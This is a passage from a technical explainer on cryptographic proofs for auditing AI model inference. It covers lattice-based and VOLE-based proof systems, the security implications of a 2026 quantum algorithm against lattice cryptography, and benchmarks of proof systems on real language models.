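Checking only the merged vector isn't enough either. The vector (9, 0, 0, 0) has the same commitment as u, since 2·9 = 18, but 9 is not an allowed entry. Suppose a cheating prover uses it in place of u. If the challenge is 3, the merged vector is (11, 0, 1, 1), and the auditor can see that 11 is too large. But if the challenge is 2, 2·9 = 18 becomes 1, and the merged vector is (2, 0, 1, 1), which looks as short as an honest one. So the prover has to show that each vector was short before the merge.

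One method uses an equation that only small numbers satisfy. The condition x(x − 1) = 0 holds for 0 and 1 and fails for 9, because 9·8 = 72 is 4 modulo 17. A sum-check can test it for every entry at once. For a wider range of numbers the equation would have a high degree, so the prover first splits the vector into digits. In binary, (1, 3, 1, 4) becomes

(1, 1, 1, 0) + 2·(0, 1, 0, 0) + 4·(0, 0, 0, 1).

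The commitments to the three parts are 16, 5 and 13. The auditor checks that 16 + 2·5 + 4·13 = 78, which reduces to 10, the commitment to the merged vector. The prover then continues with the three short vectors, so the numbers stay within bounds.

Another method uses random projections. The auditor sends 256 random lists of −1s, 0s and 1s. For each list, the prover replies with the sum of its vector's entries, weighted by the numbers in that list. If half of the numbers in the lists are zero, the 256 replies form a vector whose squared length is on average 128 times that of the original, so a long vector is extremely unlikely to produce a short one. The prover sends only 256 numbers, however many entries its vector has, but must also prove that it computed them correctly.

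### LaBRADOR, Greyhound and the folding schemes

LaBRADOR, which Ward Beullens and Gregor Seiler published in 2022, uses random projections. The prover divides its secret data into many short vectors and commits to each. The verifier sends a small random factor for each vector, and the prover multiplies the vectors by their factors and adds the results into a single vector. The verifier could check the equations using this vector and some products of the original vectors. To save space, the prover uses the same protocol to prove that it knows them instead of sending them. After several rounds, the remaining data is small enough to send.

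A LaBRADOR proof for about a million equations (2^20) takes 58 kilobytes at 128 bits of security. Beullens and Seiler say this is about a tenth the size of earlier quantum-safe proofs. However, the verifier's work grows in proportion to the number of equations, which is a problem for a large model. The basic protocol is also designed for short proofs rather than zero knowledge, so a company would have to add masking to keep its weights secret.

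Greyhound, by Ngoc Khanh Nguyen and Seiler (2024), is a polynomial commitment, which makes it a more direct replacement for KZG. It arranges the coefficients in a square, as Ligero does, but uses LaBRADOR to prove the last steps instead of sending long rows and columns. The verifier's work grows only with the square root of the number of coefficients. For 2^30 coefficients, the opening proof is 53 kilobytes. Hachi, a 2026 successor for polynomials in many variables, uses sum-check to make verification faster. Akita, the commitment in the September 2026 version of Jolt, is another lattice-based polynomial commitment.

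The other designs are folding schemes. Dan Boneh and Binyi Chen published LatticeFold, the first lattice-based folding scheme, in 2024. It splits vectors into digits and tests their size with sum-check, as described above. LatticeFold+, from 2025, has a more efficient size test and shortens the proofs by committing to lists of commitments. Boneh and Chen report that its prover is five to ten times faster than LatticeFold's.

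Neo, by Wilson Nguyen and Srinath Setty (2025), works with ordinary small prime fields, while LatticeFold requires the prover to pack many field elements into each polynomial. In Neo, the work of committing to numbers grows in proportion to their bit length, so committing to a single bit takes 1/32 of the work of committing to a 32-bit number. This suits neural networks, whose weights developers often round to 8 or even 4 bits.

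Folding schemes usually need recursion, which means proving a circuit that computes the Fiat–Shamir hash. Chen's Symphony (2025) avoids this by merging many statements at once. This saves the work of proving hashes and removes a potential weakness, since the 2025 attack on GKR with Fiat–Shamir relies on a circuit that can compute its own challenges.

For a polynomial with 2^30 coefficients, Greyhound's proof is 53 kilobytes, about a sixteenth of the 848 KiB that the hash-based scheme WHIR needs with proven parameters. The comparison is rough because the two schemes use different fields and security arguments. A KZG proof is 48 bytes, about a thousand times smaller than Greyhound's. WHIR is faster to verify than Greyhound, taking 6.6 milliseconds rather than seconds.

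Greyhound's smaller proofs are only a modest advantage for an audit, since an auditor can easily handle WHIR's larger ones. The ability to fold a model layer by layer could matter more, because the prover's time and memory are the main obstacles to proving large models.

**Use on neural networks.** As of December 2026, no developer of these lattice-based systems appears to have published a proof of a neural network's answer, so the advantages of lattice-based folding for large models are still predictions. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), an overview of proofs about AI models, describes hash-based and elliptic-curve commitments. Jolt could in principle prove a neural network's answer because it proves the execution of ordinary programs, but proving each processor instruction takes far more work than proving a matrix product directly.

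The argument that two different openings of the same commitment yield an SIS solution also covers quantum attackers, but a complete proof system needs the stricter collapse-binding property. Ajtai commitments have this property if LWE is hard. In 2022, Russell Lai, Giulio Malavolta and Nicholas Spooner used it to prove that lattice versions of Bulletproofs are sound against quantum provers when the verifier sends its challenges interactively. Their result does not automatically extend to every later system or to the Fiat–Shamir transform.

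### Structured and unstructured lattices

If the matrix A is completely random, the lattice is unstructured. With 1,024 rows, 2^24 columns and 32-bit entries, A would fill 64 GiB. The prover could generate the entries from a short seed instead of storing them, but would still have to compute with all 17 billion.

Most practical systems therefore build A from blocks that follow a pattern. They treat each group of n numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and replace Xⁿ by −1 whenever it appears. With n = 2, for example,

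(2 + 5X)(1 + X) = 2 + 7X + 5X² = −3 + 7X.

Multiplying by 2 + 5X has the same effect as multiplying by the 2×2 matrix with rows (2, −5) and (5, 2). Two numbers determine all four entries of this matrix. With n = 64, a block of 4,096 entries needs only 64 numbers, so the 64 GiB matrix shrinks to 1 GiB. Fast polynomial multiplication also reduces the computation.

Lattices with this structure are called module lattices. If n is a power of two, the polynomials form a power-of-two cyclotomic ring of degree n. The rank k is roughly the number of polynomials in each vector. The module versions of SIS and LWE are called Module-SIS and Module-LWE. NIST, the US standards agency, chose module lattices for ML-KEM, which sets up encryption keys, and ML-DSA, a signature scheme. Both use n = 256.

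The structure could also help an attacker. According to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), the most practical attacks essentially ignore this structure, so designers assume that structured lattices are as hard to break as unstructured ones. Anthropic's algorithm shows that this assumption fails for quantum attackers when n is extremely large.

### Anthropic's quantum algorithm

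On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a collection of results about lattices. The main one, which an AI model discovered, is a quantum algorithm for some module-lattice problems over power-of-two cyclotomic rings. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, gives its running time as

n^(poly(k)·log n),

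where poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank. For a fixed rank, this is quasi-polynomial in n, meaning that it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential function such as 2ⁿ. The simplest quasi-polynomial function, n^(log₂ n), is 2^64 for n = 256 and 2^400 for n = 2^20, while 2ⁿ would be 2^256 and about 2^1,000,000.

The formula multiplies the exponent by poly(k) and leaves out constants, so 2^64 is not the number of operations needed to break ML-KEM. A factor of 16 in the exponent turns 2^64 into 2^1,024. CIRG used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate how much computation it needs. It found that even 2^1,000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards, under assumptions that favour the attacker. Older attacks need vastly less computation and are already far beyond practical reach. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum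 cryptography is still safe* (2026) puts the running time at longer than the life of the galaxy. By comparison, estimates for breaking a KZG setup on BLS12-381 are below 2^28 Toffoli gates.

Part of the difference comes from how designers increase security. The algorithm's advantage appears as n grows, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and raise k. Just before the paper appeared, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that Ring-LWE (the case of rank 1) and Module-LWE could no longer count as hard for quantum computers. After the release, he added that the running time is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank, so the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether someone can improve that part. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes this update and a Reuters report that the discovery had lowered Anthropic's "long-term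 confidence" in the two standards.

CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, but considers it an open question whether the improvements will make practical systems easier to break. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography and using the highest security level each application can support.

### Does the algorithm apply to proof systems?

Encryption standards such as ML-KEM depend on Module-LWE, while the binding of a lattice-based commitment depends on Module-SIS. CIRG lists versions of Ring- and Module-LWE among the problems the algorithm solves. EconoTimes' *a16z Urges Broader Post-Quantum Defenses After Anthropic Presents Algorithm* (2026) reports that a16z, the developer of Jolt, considers both Module-LWE and Module-SIS affected. This is plausible, since solving Module-SIS means finding a short vector in a module lattice. However, the difficulty depends heavily on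 how short the vector must be, and proof systems often have to allow longer vectors than signature schemes do. The public assessments do not specify which combinations of modulus and length limit the algorithm covers.

The algorithm seems to gain little advantage from the rings used in proof systems. LaBRADOR's ring is a power-of-two cyclotomic, so it belongs to the affected family, but its degree n is only 64. A total of 1,024 rows therefore takes 16 rows of polynomials, compared with four when n = 256. The lattice in the SIS problem must have a rank at least one more than the number of rows, so at least 17. The smaller n and larger k are both further from the case where the algorithm is strong.

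On 1 December, Justin Thaler, the textbook's author and a research partner at Andreessen Horowitz, examined how the attack affects Jolt. He left Jolt's estimated security unchanged because the attack would take too long at practical sizes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic quantum attack leaves Jolt security estimate unchanged* (2026). His firm has a stake in the answer, but his conclusion agrees with CIRG's estimates for the two standards.

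Some designs avoid power-of-two rings. For one common 64-bit prime, Neo replaces Xⁿ + 1 with X^54 + X^27 + 1, which is outside the family CIRG describes. Other rings are not necessarily safer. Researchers showed in 2025 that attacks that exploit the ring's structure gain a modest advantage on ordinary computers in every cyclotomic ring except the power-of-two ones.

### Are unstructured lattices safer?

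Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack using ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, structured or unstructured. Its companion papers strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. CIRG regards this as "meaningful evidence" for their post-quantum security. Aaronson has long asked why standards bodies did not accept larger keys to give attackers less structure to exploit. That trade is less attractive in a proof system, because the prover computes with millions or billions of numbers and would lose the savings from structure on every one.

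Ordinary computers have also made some progress against structured lattices. CIRG mentions recent attacks that are slightly faster than exponential and use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) gives an algorithm of similar speed for problems like the one behind ML-KEM. For a total dimension N = kn, its time and memory are both about

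2^(N/(2 ln ln N)).

The algorithm improves on an exponential one by dividing the exponent by ln ln N, which grows extremely slowly. Ignoring lower-order terms, the exponent is about 0.27N for N = 512 and still 0.19N for N = 1,000,000. The formula describes very large lattices and does not estimate how much computation an attack on a real system would take.

In August 2026, Daniel Simon, whose 1994 quantum algorithm inspired Shor's, claimed a result that would have weakened proofs based on either kind of lattice. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) covers the dispute. Simon's draft addressed the dihedral coset problem, in which the attacker receives many quantum states, each a superposition of a random number x and the shifted number x + s, and must find s. Oded Regev connected this problem to lattices in 2004, but the best known algorithm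 for it took about 2^√n steps, up to a constant in the exponent. A polynomial-time algorithm would have threatened ordinary LWE directly, so switching to unstructured lattices would not have helped.

Within ten days, Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry proved that the algorithm cannot work, because it either gives wrong answers or needs at least about 2^(n/9) steps. The algorithm processes a numerical label from each quantum state but uses little more than the top third of the label's digits. They showed that any algorithm of this type that keeps so little information can predict the last bit of s barely better than by guessing. They also released a computer-checkable version of the proof. Simon responded with a revised draft in October, but the three have not withdrawn their result.

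Yilei Chen had made a similar claim in 2024 and withdrew it within days. Neither claim weakened lattice cryptography, but both targeted LWE itself, which structured and unstructured lattice systems both rely on. A correct algorithm of this kind could break both types of system, but it would not affect hash-based proofs.

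## Could an auditor use a proof that only the auditor can check?

Anyone can check a hash-based or lattice-based proof. An audit may not need public checking, because it often has a single auditor whom the company knows in advance. A designated-verifier proof convinces only the verifier who holds a secret. Most practical designs use vector oblivious linear evaluation (VOLE), a protocol that gives the company numbers with tags and gives the auditor a key for checking them. An auditor who already has the weights can use sum-check alone, without VOLE.

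### Values, tags and a secret key

The auditor picks one secret key for the whole session. For each of the company's values, the auditor also holds a random number, the mask, and the company holds a tag, with

tag = key · value + mask.

For the neuron with weights 3 and 5, suppose the key is 7, the masks are 4 and 2, and all arithmetic is modulo 17. The tags are then 7·3 + 4 = 25 ≡ 8 and 7·5 + 2 = 37 ≡ 3. The company sees the weights and tags, while the auditor sees the key and masks.

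To reveal the first weight, the company sends 3 and its tag, 8, and the auditor checks the equation. To pass the weight off as 4, the company would need the tag 7·4 + 4 = 32, which is 15 modulo 17. That is the real tag plus the key, 7, so a company that could find it would know the key. A guess has a 1 in 17 chance of succeeding here, and about a 1 in 2^61 chance with a 61-bit prime. A quantum computer doesn't improve these odds, because the company's tags contain no information about the key.

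**Addition** needs no messages between the company and the auditor. For the public inputs 2 and 4, the company computes the neuron's sum, 2·3 + 4·5 = 26, which is 9 modulo 17. It combines the tags in the same way to get 2·8 + 4·3 = 28, which is 11 modulo 17. The auditor combines the masks to get 2·4 + 4·2 = 16. To prove that the sum is 9 without revealing the weights, the company sends the tag 11. The auditor checks the tag by computing 7·9 + 16 = 79, which is also 11 modulo 17.

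**Multiplication** of two hidden values, such as a weight and an intermediate result, takes more work. Suppose the company claims that z = xy, and that x, y and z have the tags s, t and u. The auditor multiplies the masks of x and y, then adds the key times the mask of z. Since each mask equals tag − key·value, the result is

s·t + key·(u − x·t − y·s) + key²·(xy − z).

If the claim is true, the last term, which contains key², vanishes. The company can compute both s·t and the bracket after it, so it sends these two numbers. The auditor checks that the first number plus the key times the second equals its own result. For 3·5 = 15 with mask 1 and key 7, working modulo 17, the third tag is 7·15 + 1 = 106 = 4. The auditor's result is 4·2 + 7·1 = 15. The company sends 8·3 = 24 = 7 and 4 − 3·3 − 5·8 = −45 = 6. The check passes because 7 + 7·6 = 49 = 15. If z is wrong, the key² term remains, and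 the company's numbers pass the check for at most two possible keys.

Sending these numbers openly would leak information about the weights, so real systems combine many checks using random factors and blind the result. The survey *SoK: Vector OLE-Based Zero-Knowledge Protocols* (Baum, Dittmer and colleagues, 2023) gives a soundness error of at most (n + 3)/p for n multiplications checked this way. For a million multiplications and a 61-bit prime, that is about 2^−41. This is acceptable in a live session, where the company gets only one attempt, but it would be far too high for a Fiat–Shamir proof.

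### Where the tags come from

VOLE first produces tags for random numbers. To commit to a weight w, the company takes a tagged random number r and sends w − r, and the auditor subtracts key·(w − r) from the mask. In the example, the company could start with r = 9, whose mask is 13 and whose tag is 8. It sends 3 − 9 = −6, and the auditor changes the mask to 13 + 42 = 55, which is 4 modulo 17. The company must send one such number for every weight and every product of hidden values, so the data grows with the model.

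The company and the auditor can create the first tags by oblivious transfer, in which a sender offers two messages and the receiver takes one. The sender doesn't learn which one, and the receiver learns nothing about the other. They run one transfer for each bit of the key. For the bit worth 4, for example, the company offers a random number a and the number a − 4r. The auditor takes a − 4r if the bit is 1 and a if it is 0. The company's random numbers add up to the tag, and the numbers the auditor receives add up to tag − key·r, which is the mask. Further checks catch a company that offers inconsistent pairs.

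Repeating this for billions of numbers would take too much communication, so the two sides expand a short tagged list into a long one. They multiply the short list by a public matrix, which needs no messages, and add a second tagged list that is zero in all but a few secret positions. Under the learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption, the result looks random. LPN resembles learning with errors, except that most errors are zero and the rest can be any size.

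Baum, Dittmer and colleagues describe LPN as currently believed to resist quantum attacks. The oblivious transfer's resistance depends on the software. Many versions rely on discrete logarithms, which Shor's algorithm can compute, while others rely on lattices. An attacker who breaks the oblivious transfer learns either the auditor's key or the company's hidden values, depending on the design.

To cheat, a company has to find the key before the session ends, so a future quantum computer would not help with a session held in 2026. The secrecy of the weights is more exposed, because w − r hides w only as long as r looks random. Anyone who stores the messages could recover the weights if LPN is broken later. A KZG-based PLONK proof with proper blinding does not have this weakness, because its zero knowledge is statistical.

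### Mystique and its successors

*Mystique* (Weng, Yang and colleagues, 2021) used VOLE to prove the answers of image classifiers with up to 101 layers, with an accuracy loss of 0.02%. *A New Paradigm for Efficient and Scalable Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Weng, 2024) gives detailed performance figures for two ordinary cloud machines with a 200-megabit connection. The table shows the case closest to an audit, with secret weights and a public image of 32 × 32 pixels.

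| Network | Weights | Data sent per answer | Time per answer | Time to link weights to c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 62,000 | 16.5 MB | 5.5 s | 1.7 s |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 1.27 GB | 336 s | 646 s |
| ResNet-101 | 42.5 million | 1.98 GB | 541 s | 1,169 s |

The last column covers proving that the tagged weights are the ones behind the company's public commitment c. Every audit needs this step because tags bind the company only towards one auditor. Mystique does this by evaluating, inside the proof, a cipher-like function on every 64 bits of the weights. The first ResNet-101 answer therefore takes about 28 minutes, but the company can spread the linking time over many answers.

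Language models are far larger. Committing to 7 billion weights, at one 61-bit number each, would require sending about 53 gigabytes before the first answer.

Later systems are faster than Mystique, which spent more than 80% of its time for ResNet-101 on non-linear functions because the proof had to convert numbers into bits and back. In *Scalable Zero-knowledge Proofs for Non-linear Functions in Machine Learning*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2024) split numbers into digits of 5 to 12 bits and look each one up in a small table. This made the non-linear functions 50 to 179 times faster. The speedup for a whole proof is smaller because the linear layers still take time. A framework listed in May 2024 by the cryptographers' association IACR (2024) was reportedly 41 times faster than Mystique on the whole of ResNet-101. It also handles transformers, the networks behind language models.

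*LogVOLE* (Ng, Rindal and Shah, 2026) reduces the amount of data sent. The company sends short digests of its values, which the two sides expand into tags for the full list. Proving a product of two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes about 4 seconds on one processor thread and 226 kilobytes of communication, whereas committing to one such matrix in the usual way would take about 8 megabytes. LogVOLE also has a mode in which the auditor publishes reusable parameters and the company replies with a single message, so they don't need to be online at the same time.

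However, LogVOLE relies on Ring-LWE, which has rank 1, the case most favourable to Anthropic's quantum algorithm. The algorithm's effect at LogVOLE's parameters needs a separate estimate.

Giving up public checking does not guarantee a faster proof either. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that its non-interactive system for language models is nearly 279 times faster than that of Hao and colleagues.

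### Why a court would not accept the record

An auditor who holds the key and masks can compute a valid tag for any value. In the neuron example, the auditor could forge a proof that the sum was 10 by writing down the tag 7·10 + 16 = 86, which reduces to 1. A record of the session is therefore not proof to anyone else, even with a timestamp. A court would have to trust the auditor's word, and a second regulator would have to run a new session with its own key. This also benefits the company, because its rivals couldn't use a leaked record as proof.

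The auditor also has to protect the key. A company that stole it from the auditor's computer during the session could forge every answer. Hash-based proofs avoid this risk because the verifier holds no secret.

### VOLE-in-the-head

*Publicly Verifiable Zero-Knowledge and Post-Quantum Signatures From VOLE-in-the-Head* (Baum, Braun and colleagues) shows how to make VOLE proofs that anyone can check. The company runs the VOLE by itself and learns the key only after committing to its numbers.

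Suppose it picks four random numbers, 5, 8, 1 and 12, labels them 0 to 3, and commits to each. Their sum is 26, or 9, which serves as the random value r. The tag is the sum of each number times its label, 0·5 + 1·8 + 2·1 + 3·12 = 46, or 12. A Fiat–Shamir hash now chooses the key, say 2, and the company reveals every number except the one labelled 2. The mask is

12 − 2·9 = (0 − 2)·5 + (1 − 2)·8 + (2 − 2)·1 + (3 − 2)·12.

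The hidden number is multiplied by zero, so anyone can compute the mask, −6 or 11, without learning r.

This replaces oblivious transfer and LPN with hash functions and similar tools, which Shor's algorithm does not threaten, but it makes the proof larger. With only four possible keys, a cheater guesses the right one a quarter of the time, so the check has to be repeated. Even with 256 possible keys, reaching 128-bit security takes 16 repetitions, and the company has to send roughly 16 times as much data for each value. By this rough estimate, a proof like Mystique's for ResNet-101 would exceed 30 gigabytes.

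The method works well for small statements. Baum and colleagues used it to build FAEST, a signature scheme based on the AES cipher, with signatures of 5.6 to 6.6 kilobytes. Signatures in the smallest version of SPHINCS+, a hash-based scheme, are 7.9 kilobytes.

### Checking a random path instead

An auditor can also check only a small part of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the company commits to its weights with a Merkle tree and, for each answer, to the output of every neuron. The auditor then picks a random output neuron. The company opens that neuron's value, weights and inputs, and the auditor recomputes the value. Next, the auditor picks one of those inputs at random and checks the neuron that produced it, and so on back to the model's input.

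On the 7-billion-weight model Llama-2-7B, committing to the neurons' values took 5.8 milliseconds. A full zero-knowledge proof with an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds on the same machine. The data for one path is about 3.4 megabytes, and checking it takes 12 milliseconds.

The guarantee, which Anchuri and colleagues call other-model soundness, is much weaker than soundness. The auditor detects a company that runs a noticeably different model and commits to that model's real values. This relies on the observation that neural networks with different behaviour also differ in many internal values. In tests comparing the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B, the differences grew towards the later layers and were visible on every path tested. Values forged with gradient descent also failed, on about 3.5 million paths.

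A more careful cheater can change a single neuron. Suppose the last hidden layer of the hiring model has 4,096 neurons. The company alters one enough to reject an applicant and calculates everything after it correctly. A random path exposes the lie only if it passes through the altered neuron, which has a 1 in 4,096 chance of happening. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave security against arbitrary cheating on language models as an open problem. They suggest that their guarantee extends to arbitrary cheating for yes-or-no classifiers, but this attack seems to work there too.

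Checking more paths makes detection more likely but reveals more of the model, because the protocol is not zero-knowledge. To catch the altered neuron with 95% probability, the auditor would have to open about 95% of the neurons in its layer, along with their weights. *Sable* has a milder version of this problem. Its main proof is not zero-knowledge either, and *Sable* estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. The prover could instead prove the path in zero knowledge, and that proof would still be far smaller than one about the whole network.

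The commitments use only SHA-256, so Shor's algorithm does not break them. The scheme also assumes that forging a consistent set of internal values is hard, but the only evidence for this comes from experiments on ordinary computers. The auditor must also choose the path live, since Fiat–Shamir would let the company retry until the path avoided the altered neuron.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) checks larger pieces. The company commits to the whole run, then proves the first and last chunks of the model and a random selection of those in between. For TinyLlama, a small language model, committing to the run and proving five of the 45 middle chunks took 277 seconds, compared with 1,256 for all 45. If only one middle chunk is false, the chance of catching it is 5/45, or 11%.

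Proving only a sample of chunks can take more work than proving them all. Suppose the company cheats on 5% of its decisions and falsifies one middle chunk each time. With full proofs, 60 random challenges catch it with about 95% probability. With five chunks per challenge, the auditor needs about 540 challenges for the same probability, and the company's total proving time roughly doubles. Sampling saves work if the cheating affects most chunks, as it would if the company ran a different model throughout.

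## Which proof systems have been run on real models, and at what cost?

The largest language model with a published proof of inference has about 400 billion weights. The proof comes from FlashProve, a hash-based prototype that Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced on 2 November. Most earlier systems rely on elliptic curves, often with KZG, so a large quantum computer could forge their proofs. Hash-based systems now handle larger models and appear to be faster, but their proofs are much bigger. No published test on a large model changes only the commitment scheme, so the exact overhead of post-quantum security is unknown.

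### Published results

EZKL is a toolkit that turns a neural network into a circuit and proves its output. South and colleagues used it for their verifiable evaluations, and *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) timed it on small networks. Anchuri and colleagues measured zkLLM, a system from 2024. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proved whole replies from two small language models, and *Seal, Then Sample* applied the same software to a much larger one. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) converted DeepSeek-V3 into a provable version called ZK-DeepSeek. The figures for zkPyTorch, a compiler for neural networks, and for the start-up Attestable come from noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a review of published numbers. The figures for zkGPT and most of those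 for FlashProve come from *Sable*, which compares them with its own.

Every elliptic-curve system in the table relies on the discrete logarithm problem being hard, and every hash-based system relies on the security of its hash function. A dash marks a missing figure.

| System | Commitment | What was proved | Proving time and hardware | Proof size | Checking time | Post-quantum as run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
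| EZKL (2025 test) | KZG, BN254 | LeNet-5, a small image classifier | 66 s, 8-core CPU | 767 kB | 0.1 s | no |
| zkLLM (2024) | Hyrax, BLS12-381 | Llama-2-7B | 388 s, GPU | 183 kB | 2.4 s | no |
| zkGPT (2025) | elliptic curve | GPT-2, one token | 22 s, CPU | – | – | no |
| ZK-DeepSeek (2025) | inner-product argument, Pasta curves | parts of DeepSeek-V3, 24 tokens | 57 hours for one matrix product, desktop computer | 32–36 kB | 0.3 s | no |
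| DeepProve (2026) | HyperKZG, BN254 | Gemma 3, whole replies | 86 tokens a minute | – | 1–3.7 s | no |
| *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) | HyperKZG, BN254 | Llama-2-70B, 5 of 163 chunks | 1,259 s, CPU server with 2 TB of memory | 4.3 MiB | 46 s | no |
| zkPyTorch (2025) | depends on configuration | Llama-3 8B | 150 s per token, one CPU core | – | – | unclear |
| Attestable (2026) | undisclosed | Gemma 4 31B, 16,000 tokens | 53 tokens a second, one H100 GPU | 4.4–7.9 MiB | 0.2–0.6 s | claimed |
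| *Sable* (2026) | BaseFold, BLAKE3 hash | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s, one RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 135 MiB | 19 s | yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | Reed–Solomon code, BLAKE2b hash | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights, 1,024 tokens | 111 tokens a second, one H100 GPU | 18.8 MB | – | yes |

The sources disagree about how much zkLLM covers. Anchuri and colleagues report 388 seconds for the entire inference, while Gailly and colleagues say that zkLLM handles only particular components, such as the softmax function. *Sable* calls zkLLM's commitment scheme pairing-based, but zkLLM uses Hyrax, which needs no pairing, though Shor's algorithm would break either kind.

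### Checking the label

The same proof system can use different commitment schemes. Earlier accounts described DeepProve as hash-based, and *Bionetta* (2025) found that DeepProve's proofs easily reached several megabytes even for small networks, which is typical of hash-based systems. But the 2026 code behind *Seal, Then Sample* uses HyperKZG, a version of KZG for polynomials in many variables. Anyone who found the trapdoor τ could forge its proofs, even though the code uses a hash function, BLAKE3, for the Fiat–Shamir transform.

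Halo2, the proof system used by EZKL and an older compiler called ZKML, works with either KZG or an inner-product argument, neither of which is post-quantum. EZKL normally uses KZG, while *NanoZK* (2026) uses the inner-product argument on the Pallas curve.

This matters because auditors may choose a tool from a checklist. In their 2025 survey, Scaramuzza and colleagues narrowed 1,427 search results to 30 papers on proof systems and derived five properties that a system for validating AI should have: non-interactivity, a transparent setup, standard representations of the computation, succinctness and post-quantum security. They found that nearly all modern systems are succinct, but fewer are post-quantum secure. Groth16 and PLONK, which they consider a good match for matrix operations, both lack post-quantum security in their usual form, and they suggest STARKs for anyone who needs it. In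 the table above, only *Sable* and FlashProve are post-quantum secure and have designs public enough for outsiders to check.

The follow-up paper applied the checklist to a sample audit of a credit-scoring model and selected EZKL, which it describes as having a transparent setup and being "considered to be quantum secure". KZG has neither property. The paper's workflow includes a step that generates common public parameters, and whoever runs that step for KZG could keep τ.

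For some systems, post-quantum security has to be checked release by release. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists Jolt Atlas alongside EZKL and ZKML as a general framework for neural networks. Jolt Atlas builds on Jolt, which has switched to a lattice-based commitment, so an auditor would have to check whether a given version of Jolt Atlas has also switched. Expander, the prover behind zkPyTorch, supports both hash-based and elliptic-curve commitments. Attestable claims post-quantum security and 100 bits of security, but noze points out that the company has not named its proof system or published an analysis.

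SP1 and RISC Zero, which prove that an ordinary computer program ran correctly, use hash-based commitments internally, but many blockchain users wrap the resulting proofs in a pairing-based proof. Neither system appears to have a published timing for a large language model.

### KZG on a 70-billion-weight model

*Seal, Then Sample* divided Llama-2-70B into 163 chunks, with two for each of the 80 layers and three at the ends. It proved the first chunk, the last chunk and three chosen at random. The verifier does not need the model's weights to check the result.

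If exactly one of the 161 chunks is false, checking three at random has a 3/161, or 1.9%, chance of catching it. With Fiat–Shamir, the company could also retry until the sample missed its false chunks, and one attempt on GPT-2 takes only 12.5 milliseconds. The auditor therefore has to supply fresh randomness after the company commits. The proof also leaks information about the weights, because the software adds no masking.

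The timing run used a test setup generated on the spot instead of in a ceremony, which is fine for measuring speed but not for a real audit.

Elliptic-curve schemes also use a lot of memory. Each number in BN254's field takes 32 bytes, so 70 billion weights take 2.24 terabytes. In the 31-bit fields common in hash-based systems, the same weights would take 280 gigabytes. *Seal, Then Sample* kept the weights on disk as integers and converted them in batches, which held peak memory during loading and commitment to about 387 gigabytes.

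*ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) breaks a model into small standard operations and proves each one separately. It then merges the many small proofs by multiplying their commitments by random factors and adding them up, which works because KZG commitments are additive. Merging many pairs in parallel, rather than in sequence, made proving up to six times faster. The system supports 61 kinds of layer and can prove every model in the edge category of MLPerf, a standard suite of AI benchmarks. For comparison, Chen and colleagues estimate that a general-purpose circuit tool could take hundreds of hours to prove one run of Llama-2-7B. Since Merkle roots cannot be added, a post-quantum ZKTorch would need a new way to merge proofs as well as a new commitment.

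### Elliptic curves without a trapdoor

ZK-DeepSeek uses Kimchi, a relative of PLONK that replaces KZG with an inner-product argument and so has no trapdoor. It cuts each calculation into small segments, proves them one by one, and merges the proofs recursively into one. The recursion uses the Pasta curves, a pair of elliptic curves chosen so that a proof made on either curve is easy to verify with the arithmetic of the other. The final proof is 32 to 36 kilobytes and takes about a third of a second to check.

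DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, but Wang timed only selected parts of it, on 24 tokens. One part multiplies the data by a 7,168 × 512 matrix, which has about 3.7 million weights. Proving this product took 204,138 seconds (57 hours), or more than two milliseconds for each of its roughly 88 million multiplications. The softmax step in one layer took another 11 hours.

About 95% of the 57 hours went into proofs about the weight matrix alone. The company can reuse these proofs for later inputs, so the next multiplication by the same weights would take about two and a half hours. That would still be far too slow for a model with tens of thousands of such matrices. Wang's prover ran on an ordinary processor, and Wang expects a GPU version to be several orders of magnitude faster.

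zkLLM also uses elliptic curves but took only 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion weights, so the curves are not the main reason for ZK-DeepSeek's delay. zkLLM runs on a GPU and checks whole matrix products with sum-check, while ZK-DeepSeek expresses them as general-purpose circuits and spends much of its computation on recursion. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended zkLLM's approach to proofs of fine-tuning, a limited form of further training, on models with up to 13 billion weights.

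*NanoZK* handles a model layer by layer, also with an inner-product argument. According to noze, it measured complete layers only up to a width of 128 numbers per token. Its figure of 68 seconds for a layer of GPT-2's width (768) is a projection for a GPU.

### A hash-based proof of a whole reply

*Sable* proves all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights, for every token of a reply. The proof also covers the rule for ending the reply and any random word choices, which must follow from a seed the company did not choose.

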